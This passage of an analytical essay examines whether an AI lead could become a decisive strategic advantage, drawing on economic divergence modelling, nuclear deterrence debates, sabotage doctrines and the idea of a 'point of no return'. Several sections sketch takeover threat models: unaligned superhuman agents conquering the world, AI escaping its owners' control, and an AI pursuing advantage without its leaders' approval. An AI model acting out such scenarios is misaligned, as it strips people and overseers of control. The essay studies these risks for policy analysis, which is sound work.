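change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | How fast the technology gap closes by itself (if negative) or feeds on itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
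| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much of an income gap turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
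| Δy | The gap in income per person | Calculated |

In the technology equation, the leader's head start, φ, adds to the gap for a few months and then fades. After that, the gap depends on λx and β. If λx is negative, knowledge spreads and the follower catches up; at −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps to build still better AI, so the gap widens by itself. The β term adds what the leader learns from using AI more. It uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps because the leader can learn only from AI that it has the hardware to run.

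The deployment equation works in a similar way, with a penalty when deployment gets ahead of hardware. In the hardware equation, the leader spends part of its extra income on chips, data centres and energy. Income itself depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines:

Δy = α·Δκ + (1 − α)·(Δx + Δz)

Here Δκ is the gap in capital per person and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. When hardware is scarce, Δh replaces Δz. The model also assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, with each unit of AI labour 1 to 16 times as productive as a person.

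Kokotajlo's cars fit into this framework. If a project's progress is proportional to what it already knows, and nobody shares anything, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same, so λx = 0. Published research makes λx negative. For the ratio to grow without help from deployment or income, λx must be positive, which means a project's growth rate must rise as its AI improves.

### When the gap widens

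After the head start has faded, the gaps either close or grow. If hardware is plentiful and λx is negative, they grow when

β·ρ > λx·λz

Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. The left side measures how strongly using AI improves the technology and better technology gets more people to use AI. The right side measures how quickly the gaps in technology and deployment would otherwise close. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so the right side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the leader's advantage fades. If both are 0.9, the left side is 0.81 and the advantage grows, even though rivals copy the technology quickly.

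The model has four cases, because hardware may be plentiful or scarce and investors may respond quickly or slowly to a rise in productivity. The flywheel condition applies unchanged when hardware is plentiful and investment is fast. Slow investment delays the effect on income but doesn't change whether the technology gap grows.

Scarce hardware changes the condition itself. With fast investment, the gap grows when

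β·μ > λx·(λh + μ)

When hardware is scarce, the leader has to turn income into hardware before it can deploy more AI and learn from it, which usually makes it harder for the gap to grow. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, all three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The gap would grow if hardware were plentiful (0.08 > 0.0225) but stays bounded when it is scarce (0.01 < 0.015). If the leader invests enough of its income, however, the shortage protects its lead, because the poorer follower cannot afford to build at the same rate. When investment is also slow, the same loop operates with a longer delay, and no single short inequality describes it.

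### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. He marked the runs in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. To reach that ratio from equality, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year for twenty years. A leader that then spent 10% of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's output each year.

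The blocs converged in roughly 20% of the runs. About half of all runs reached the hundredfold gap, and 96% of those had self-reinforcing AI progress (a positive λx). Of the 82 that reached the gap without self-reinforcing progress, 80 did so through reinvestment in hardware and only two through the flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually runs into a shortage of hardware. The runs with self-reinforcing progress took about ten years on average to reach the gap, and the others generally took longer.

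A longer head start made an extreme gap more likely without making divergence more common. With fast investment, the share of runs reaching the hundredfold gap rose from 45.8% for a three-month head start to 62% for a two-year one, while the share that converged barely changed.

The remaining runs, between 16% and 38% depending on the settings, count as a decisive economic advantage but never reached the hundredfold gap. On average, the leader in these runs was only about 30% richer after twenty years, which hardly seems decisive. The definition is based on the direction in which a gap is moving, so it includes gaps that grow too slowly to matter for decades.

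Sytsma then tested two policy packages the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. Full-stack denial represents policies such as controls on advanced chips and their supply chains. Ecosystem containment tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The figures show how often each package prevented the hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached it.

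| Policy and strength | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial worked far better against a lead that depended on money and hardware than against one in which AI was improving itself. When it failed to prevent the hundredfold gap in the second case, it delayed it by only 1.3 years on average. If the follower began early enough, strong denial prevented about a quarter of these outcomes.

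The results depend heavily on how strong Sytsma assumed the policies were. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.5, so in most of these runs AI progress remains self-reinforcing after the policy takes effect. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would do much better. Nobody has measured how much real export controls would lower it. The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs.

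### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew each parameter uniformly from its range, which treats every value as equally likely, so the results don't mean that divergence has an 80% chance of happening or a hundredfold gap a 50% chance. Some ranges have reasonable evidence behind them, such as the 7% to 12% of capital that wears out each year. For β and ρ he had no historical precedent, so he used the full range from 0 to 1.

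The range for λx matters most. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of it is positive, and every run with a positive value diverges under the model's stability conditions. Most of the divergence therefore follows from where Sytsma placed the ends of this range. He calculated the upper end from estimates of how much AI could speed up software research, assuming that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains with the leader. Different guesses would change the upper end substantially.

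The probability of a hundredfold gap depends heavily on the chance that progress is self-reinforcing (a positive λx). About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached the gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did (about 5%). By this rough calculation, someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave self-reinforcing progress only a one-in-ten chance would put the probability of a hundredfold gap at about 13%, compared with 51% across all the runs.

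The model also leaves out some ways a follower might respond. Its parameters stay constant, so the follower doesn't try harder to catch up as it falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if it did, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead level off at a very large size. The model also assumes that the follower can't form new alliances and that both blocs keep full control of their AI.

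Even so, the model helps clarify why some people expect rivals to catch up while others expect the leader to pull decisively ahead. They disagree about the size of a few quantities, especially those that determine whether AI progress is self-reinforcing between rivals as well as within a single project. In the model, a lead can also grow without an intelligence explosion, although the simulations suggest that this rarely produces an extreme gap within twenty years.

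A hundredfold gap is probably more than an actor would need to dominate the world by conventional force. In the discussion beneath Kokotajlo's review, one participant suggested that an AI controlling over half of world output could win by brute force. If the world were divided into two blocs with equal populations, and one were 100 times as rich as the other, the richer bloc would have 99% of output. But a poor country with a few hundred nuclear warheads can still do enormous damage.

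### How far behind the followers are now

The easiest lag to measure today is between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match the best closed models' earlier scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

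Other estimates differ somewhat. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average on its general index of capability since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) finds that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

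The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models, deliberately or by accident, on questions already on the internet. The longer figure is probably safer for a government trying to judge a rival's real abilities. *What comes next with open models*, on the Interconnects blog, puts the historical gap at 6 to 18 months and calls its stability remarkable, given the much smaller budgets of open-model developers.

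These lags fall near the bottom of Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, and Raschka's 93 days falls just below it. But they all reflect today's pace of progress. If progress sped up tenfold and the leader's stock of private discoveries didn't grow, a 93-day lead would shrink to about nine days.

If the follower's lag stayed the same while progress sped up, the capability gap would become much larger. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. It estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind, and that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. That ratio follows from a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, because 4.4 months is four-fifths of a doubling. If the doubling time fell to a tenth of that, the same 4.4-month lag would cover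 eight doublings, and the best closed models could handle tasks 256 times as long.

The evidence so far is mixed. Mozilla reports that open models have a shorter doubling time than closed ones, 3.9 months against 5.5, and that the gap resets with each cycle of releases. If those rates held, open models would catch up in less than a year. But *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies may gain a clear advantage by training their models directly on feedback from users. In Sytsma's model, β represents this loop, in which more use leads to better technology.

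Once a company releases an open-weight model, every country with enough chips can run it, even one with no AI laboratory of its own. As long as such releases continue, no leader can be ahead of those countries in publicly available AI by much more than the open-weight lag. A company or government that stopped releasing its models would remove this limit.

The figures are less informative about the leader's lead over its strongest rival, which is the lead that matters most for a decisive strategic advantage. For a leading American company, that rival may be another company with closed models. The open-weight gap also doesn't measure the gap between the United States and China, since Amazon's Ergo is American and further behind than Kimi. Public scores leave out models that companies keep for their own use, and differences in chips, factories and armed forces.

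Epoch AI compares the average gap since January to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A country with GPT-5.5 could not have conquered one with GPT-5. A lead of the same few months would become decisive only if the stronger AI could use that time to gain a far larger advantage before the follower caught up.

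## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons let a poor country resist a much richer one. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they have little power to make its government do anything it strongly opposes. Two analysts from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace give this example in Rodriguez's *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. A country can't dominate a rival that can still destroy its cities, so even an enormous AI lead would not be a decisive strategic advantage unless the leader could prevent nuclear retaliation or get its way by a route that retaliation couldn't block.

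### How the threat of retaliation works

A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to devastate the attacker in return. When two countries both have this capability, attacking first is suicidal for either, a situation known as mutual assured destruction. In theory, a country could escape this situation with a counterforce attack, which targets the enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. If the attack destroyed every weapon, the victim could not retaliate and would probably have to surrender.

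Nuclear powers protect their weapons from attack by making them hard to find or hard to destroy. The United States has missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. A few hundred well-hidden warheads may protect a country better than thousands whose locations are known.

Winter-Levy argues that in disputes between nuclear powers, resolve matters more than strength. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but on the issues Russia cares about most, its leaders can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war. The United States can still impose sanctions and compete with Russia on other issues, so nuclear weapons limit coercion but don't prevent it entirely.

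*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage from AI. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could upend the nuclear balance and decide its rivals' fate. Only the second meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that nuclear deterrence, rather than AGI itself, remains the most important element of the AGI race.

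### The claim that a few months could be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He begins with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thinks the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

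He thinks a lead of only a few months might be enough to overcome nuclear deterrence if AI began to improve itself very rapidly. In that time, AI could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman, and the first superhuman systems might be enough even before their owners deployed them widely.

The Gulf War shows how badly a large army can lose to a better-equipped one, but the coalition left Iraq's government in power, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let the side leading in AI find and disable a rival's nuclear forces, while automated factories built thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

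Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call this family of views the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The doctrine holds that automated AI research turns a small lead into one that nobody can close. The leader then uses its AI to develop decisive weapons, and finally neutralises its rivals easily or forces them to stop their own AI programmes. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control its AI throughout.

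Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give a reason to take the second step seriously. In *AI and International Security*, they imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040, navies would face a century's worth of new science. Before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first deployed, detection technology would be fifty years beyond what its designers had expected it to face at the end of its service life. The scenario is only an illustration, but it shows how weapons built to last for decades depend on science advancing at its usual pace.

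### When an interceptor costs less than a missile

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues on economic grounds that an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence. He thinks deterrence has lasted because defeating it, though physically possible, costs too much. He measures this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to neutralise each extra weapon the other side builds.

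In his example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A country trying to defend itself loses the spending contest because its rival can keep adding missiles for a tenth of what it costs to stop them. If AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and a missile still costs $1 million, defence becomes cheaper than attack.

| Price of one interceptor | Cost of stopping 100 new missiles, which cost the rival $100 million |
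|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 billion |
| $1 million | $100 million |
| $100,000 | $10 million |

Pimpale expects AI to cut costs because much of the spending in aerospace goes to cognitive work. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales account for another 21% to 22%. Some components are expensive mainly because of design and testing. A device that satellites use to determine their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

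However, the example requires a larger fall in price than Pimpale forecasts. He suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper, but the interceptor in his example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold fall would reduce its price only to $1 million, the same as the missile's. At the two launch companies, eliminating all research and administration costs would cut total costs only two- to threefold, so a tenfold fall would also require large savings in production.

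The leader might not need the full hundredfold fall if it were also much richer than its rival. At equal prices, the side with more money wins, and a leader with over ten times its rival's budget could keep up even at today's cost ratio. A decisive economic advantage of the kind Sytsma modelled could therefore make up for expensive interceptors.

Pimpale also assumes that the lagging country's costs stay the same because it lacks the leader's AI. That seems doubtful for any nuclear power with enough chips, since open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. If AI made both sides' weapons ten times cheaper, the ratio would still be ten to one in the missile's favour. The argument holds only if the gap in AI is much wider than it is now, or if takeoff is so fast that a few months make a large difference.

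Missile defence is also only one of the problems an attacker would face. According to Pimpale, the attacker would have to prevent the victim from launching on warning of the attack, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any missiles that survived, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He thinks AI would also weaken the taboo, because more accurate weapons could have smaller warheads. That might reduce the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands, and countries have started wars that killed that many people.

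### Why a 95% successful first strike leaves too much risk

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could make nuclear forces easier to find, but they object mainly that an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success. According to Rodriguez's summary of the interview, even a 95% effective first strike would not change the stakes, because the surviving 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could do unacceptable damage. Five percent of 300 warheads is 15, but a single surviving submarine could leave more, since one can carry as many as 200.

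The attacker must also succeed at every part of the attack at once. Suppose an attack has five parts, each with an independent 95% chance of complete success. All five would succeed only 77% of the time. To have a 99% chance overall, the attacker would need about a 99.8% chance on each part.

If interceptors stopped nine in ten of the 15 surviving warheads, one or two would get through. Strategists disagree about how much this reduction would matter. The dominant academic view is that losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless, so partial success is worth nothing. The other view, called damage limitation, has long been part of American policy. Its proponents argue that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a country that can limit its losses can make more credible threats. Winter-Levy regards how much damage a country would accept as a political question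 that nobody can settle in advance.

I think the case against a first strike is strongest on the matter of testing, because no amount of money solves it.

Nobody can rehearse an attack on all of another country's nuclear forces, and a trial run against its command networks might look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds of warheads based on that report.

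Rivals would also adapt, often cheaply. They could build decoys, cover roads with netting or drive their launchers faster, and none of this requires AI as good as the leader's. Decoys would also change Pimpale's ratio. If a country surrounded each missile with nine convincing decoys, the defender would need ten interceptors per missile, which at $100,000 each would together cost as much as the missile. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American shield that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's.

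A nuclear power can take years to fix a weakness in its forces. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. However, it never came close to being able to destroy all of them along with the rest of the Soviet nuclear forces.

Winter-Levy adds that technological dominance doesn't always bring political control, since the United States lost its wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar point about hypothetical AI "wonder-weapons". The two wars are good evidence that occupying a country is hard when the soldiers are human and voters eventually want them home, but weaker evidence about an occupier with millions of robots.

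### What a very fast takeoff would change

Both analysts concede that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened countries can adapt. If it does, there will be periods when a country's deterrent is vulnerable.

Rivals would notice a vast new missile shield and have years to respond, but they might not notice that the leader had become much better at analysing intelligence it already collected. In a takeoff lasting a few months, the leader might learn where its rival's weapons were long before it could build the interceptors to stop any it missed. If it struck then, it would have no shield, though it might not need one if Aschenbrenner is right that superhuman hacking could disable a rival's forces by itself.

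Winter-Levy expects politics and bureaucracy to slow the military use of even a sudden breakthrough, because armed forces would need to test the technology, revise their plans and persuade cautious leaders. But an AI that held the advantage itself wouldn't need those leaders' approval, and losing several cities might not deter it if its own data centres and power supply were safe. Until AI systems can maintain their own infrastructure, though, a nuclear war could destroy them as well.

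### Turning AGI into power

A country leading in AI might try to become dominant without defeating its rivals' nuclear weapons. In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. The country would first have to convert the technology into wealth, power and influence. To do that, it would need AGI to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. For example, a better submarine design wouldn't help a country until a shipyard built the submarine.

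Stokes identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power:

1. Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity.
2. More power over what people around the world read, see and hear.
3. New military capabilities.
4. AI that acts against its owner's wishes on a large scale, or escapes control altogether.
5. Downstream political effects.

Only new military capabilities would defeat retaliation directly. Loss of control over AI would be more likely to reduce a country's power than to increase it. Economic growth and influence over information could help the leading country coerce a rival without having to defeat its nuclear weapons. But North Korea shows how little wealth alone can achieve against a nuclear-armed state, and Winter-Levy describes the record of sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns against such states as extremely mixed.

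Nuclear deterrence might be much less effective against a takeover from within than against a foreign attack. If a company or an AI gained control of a government in the way Kokotajlo described, the new rulers would also control that country's nuclear weapons, and its former leaders would have no foreign enemy to threaten.

Turning an AI lead into a military advantage also depends on how quickly organisations can absorb new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on this, and that an unprepared military would be unable to use the technology available to it.

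### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would act before anyone gained a strategic monopoly. A country watching another approach superintelligence would fear that the other might lose control of its AI, endangering everyone, or keep control and be able to dictate terms. Both outcomes threaten the observer's survival, so it has reason to sabotage the project. If each power knows this, none should expect to finish a bid for dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

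They describe an escalation ladder that runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They also think MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building them underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

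States would still have to maintain the standoff. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, since a country with good defences might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach a similar understanding not to fortify data centres. They also want states to agree on the steps of escalation, build large facilities in remote places, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

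The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, while a state practising MAIM has to attack first, based on its own judgement that a project has become too dangerous. Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable". Pruet and colleagues likewise ask whether AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing visible from outside.

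Pimpale thinks sabotage works only if it comes early, because once the lead is large enough, the leader has already trained the AI that matters. He also expects strikes on data centres or researchers to start wars. According to Pruet and colleagues, a lagging country has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but much more if they arrive abruptly. The threat of sabotage is therefore most credible in an abrupt takeoff, which also gives the least warning.

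Game theory offers the idea mixed support. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In an example with invented numbers, each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim 0. Each country does better by sabotaging whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both sabotage and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Root likewise finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, although cooperation would bring the most growth. This supports the prediction that rivals would be willing to sabotage, but Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat alone will be enough. Root then adds repeated rounds, wonder weapons and pre-emptive strikes, each of which increases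 the instability. However, shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI can create conditions for cooperation.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also writing for RAND, propose nearly the opposite policy, which they call AGI Rideout. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that it could withstand another country's lead without having to win or stop the race. Under MAIM, data centres should stay vulnerable, and hardening them looks like preparation for a bid for dominance.

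### Acting on the belief before anyone has the advantage

A country may go to war over an advantage that nobody ever gains. Suppose its leaders count domination by a rival as a loss of 100, and the likely consequences of sabotage as a loss of 20. If sabotage would work half the time, it becomes worthwhile once they put the chance of domination above 40%, and that estimate may be wrong.

There are precedents from the nuclear age. Russell proposed a preventive strike on the Soviet Union, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China became a nuclear power.

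Milder reactions are more likely than preventive war, and could begin much sooner. Pimpale expects countries that doubt their deterrents to build more weapons, give themselves less time to decide and rely more on launching at the first warning. Winter-Levy worries that they might also let lower-ranking officers authorise a launch, in case an attack cut off the leadership. Each of these measures helps preserve the ability to retaliate, but makes an accidental war more likely. Countries could take all of them years before anyone built Pimpale's cheap interceptors, or even if nobody ever did.

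Frelinger and Mueller therefore see expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as a security risk in itself, because it encourages an all-out race. Lalwani advises governments to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon or stressing the need to be first. Pruet and colleagues add that a country is less likely to act pre-emptively if it believes it has time to respond.

### How the idea entered policy in 2026

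By 2026, American officials and AI companies were using versions of this argument to support different policies. Pat Fitch, a deputy director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that "the most important thing is to get there first". Fitch was thinking at least partly of economic power, and suggested that whoever quietly used AI to deliver fusion energy or a $500 electric car could own the world economy. In May, Anthropic published two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028 and argued that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their advantage in computing power.

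In August, Stokes recommended that Washington open channels with China on AI, and noted that the two countries' leaders, after meeting in Beijing in May, had told their representatives to set one up. He also recommended simulating the circumstances in which Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI, and preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China got it first.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He also warned that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers. His statement that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world drew much of the criticism.

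These two positions are compatible if the leader is far enough ahead. Aschenbrenner had already argued that democracies should build a long lead so that they could use some of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion. A country two years ahead could pause that long and stay ahead, but one two months ahead would lose its lead. Giving up any of a lead is also harder when even a small one seems decisive. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) objected that the slowdown would help China.

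Others objected to how Amodei had described China. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, relayed Chinese complaints about his proposed restrictions in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader agreed that collaboration with China could buy time for safety, but thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it "militarily existential". In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused him of agitating for an AI Cold War.

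*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) is the reply that bears most directly on decisive strategic advantage. Bauschard agreed that the United States couldn't simply stop while China continued, but called the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asked how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Aschenbrenner and Pimpale offer possible answers, but both answers depend on a much larger capability gap than a slightly better model would provide.

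Bauschard also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all those other factors. If it didn't, nuclear weapons would be little help, because a government can hardly threaten to bomb its own country's data centres, power stations and cities.

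## The point of no return: when people can no longer steer the outcome

The point of no return is the date after which nothing people do could change how an AI takeoff turns out. A government that has lost control of its AI may pass this point and go on governing for years, with ministers giving orders, elections taking place and the army obeying. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that people who try to forecast an AI takeover should forecast this date, not the day an AI rules the world.

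His reason comes from career planning. Someone who wants to reduce the risks of AI may have to choose between work that has an effect soon and work that has an effect only later, such as a doctorate. A seven-year plan looks worthwhile if a takeover is eight years away, but it is wasted if people lose the ability to affect the outcome after five.

Kokotajlo gives three examples of how it could already be too late while people still seem to be in charge:

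1. A developer has built a superhuman AI agent but has not released it. Nobody knows how to align it, which means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend. Other developers will soon build their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Once they release theirs, the only thing able to oppose it will be another unaligned AI. The conquest may take years, but nobody can prevent it.
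2. Many weak and narrow AI systems are at work in the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than methods for making them safe, and they earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. People wish they had done the research, or built a political movement, when the opposition was weaker.
3. AI is not very capable yet except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have ruined public reasoning. The factions with the most money and data have the best tools, and everything has become so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Alternatively, the people who worry about AI have themselves fallen out or become worse at finding the truth.

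The first example is the most convincing point of no *return* because it depends on a technical problem that nobody can solve in time. The other two depend on politics, and political opposition can collapse after a bad enough accident.

Kokotajlo finds the same idea in a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord about climate change. Because the effects are so delayed, people could pass the point of no return long before the worst damage. Ord therefore thinks they should focus on the time when they can still act.

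### Measuring leverage

Kokotajlo's definition turns on losing the ability to reduce the risk "significantly", which he does not quantify. One way to make it exact is to define leverage as the most that any available action could still add to the probability of a good outcome:

leverage = P(good outcome with the best available action) − P(good outcome if people carry on as they are)

The point of no return is then the time after which leverage stays below some chosen level.

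Here is an illustration with invented numbers. On 1 January of year 1, the best available action is a treaty that would raise the chance of a good outcome from 30% to 70%, so leverage is 40 percentage points. A year later more companies have powerful AI, the treaty would work less well, and leverage is 20 points. On 1 January of year 3 it is 5 points. If leverage falls steadily between these dates and never recovers, the point of no return depends on the cut-off:

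| Cut-off | Point of no return |
|---|---|
| 30 points | July of year 1 |
| 10 points | September of year 2 |
| 2 points | Some time after 1 January of year 3 |

Which row is right depends on who is deciding, not on anything about AI. A government considering an expensive treaty might not pursue it for a change of less than 10 points, while someone who thinks billions of lives are at stake might devote a career to a change of a hundredth of a point.

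It makes more sense to count an action as "available" only if people know about it and could bring themselves to take it. Otherwise, leverage would never run out, because in principle somebody could type out the code of a perfectly safe superintelligence at any moment. Under this definition, leverage can rise because somebody has a good idea, even if nothing else changes.

Slow plans also have to start earlier than fast ones. In the illustration, a treaty that takes two months to agree could still do a lot of good if started in the spring of year 2, but a doctorate started then would end when leverage was below 5 points.

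### When leverage is low but nothing is lost

Leverage is also low when things have gone well. If the chance of a good outcome is already 98%, the best action can add at most two percentage points. If the chance is 2% and the best action would raise it to 3%, leverage is one point. With a five-point cut-off, both worlds are past the point of no return, but the first will probably turn out well. Forecasters who give a date therefore also need to say how likely a good outcome would be by then. People in the first world might still be able to ruin the outcome, for example by starting a war, even though they can do little to improve it.

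Some people can also lose their leverage before others do. Kokotajlo's definition refers to "we AI risk reducers", a small community that could lose all its influence over governments while the governments could still influence the outcome. In Sytsma's simulations, the lagging bloc could rarely stop an extreme economic gap once AI progress was reinforcing itself, though the leading bloc might still have chosen to share its technology. In an extreme case, five executives might hold nearly all the leverage, and the most useful thing anyone else could do would be to persuade them. Most people would then have passed the point of no return, but humanity as a whole would not have, because the executives could still steer the outcome.

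People may also regain control after losing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts survivors as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Leverage already accounts for most recoveries, because restoring control is itself an action. If AI systems run a country's power grid badly but engineers could take it back within a month, people have had leverage all along. It is harder to account for a recovery nobody could have planned, such as one that follows the sudden collapse of a hostile government or the discovery of an alignment method that everyone had thought impossible. This is why leverage has to *stay* below the cut-off, which people could confirm only long afterwards.

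### Handing over decisions willingly

People might also give up control on purpose. A public argument about this broke out in November 2026, after the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely. Supporters of this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less. By the same reasoning, if AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control starts to look irrational, or even unethical.

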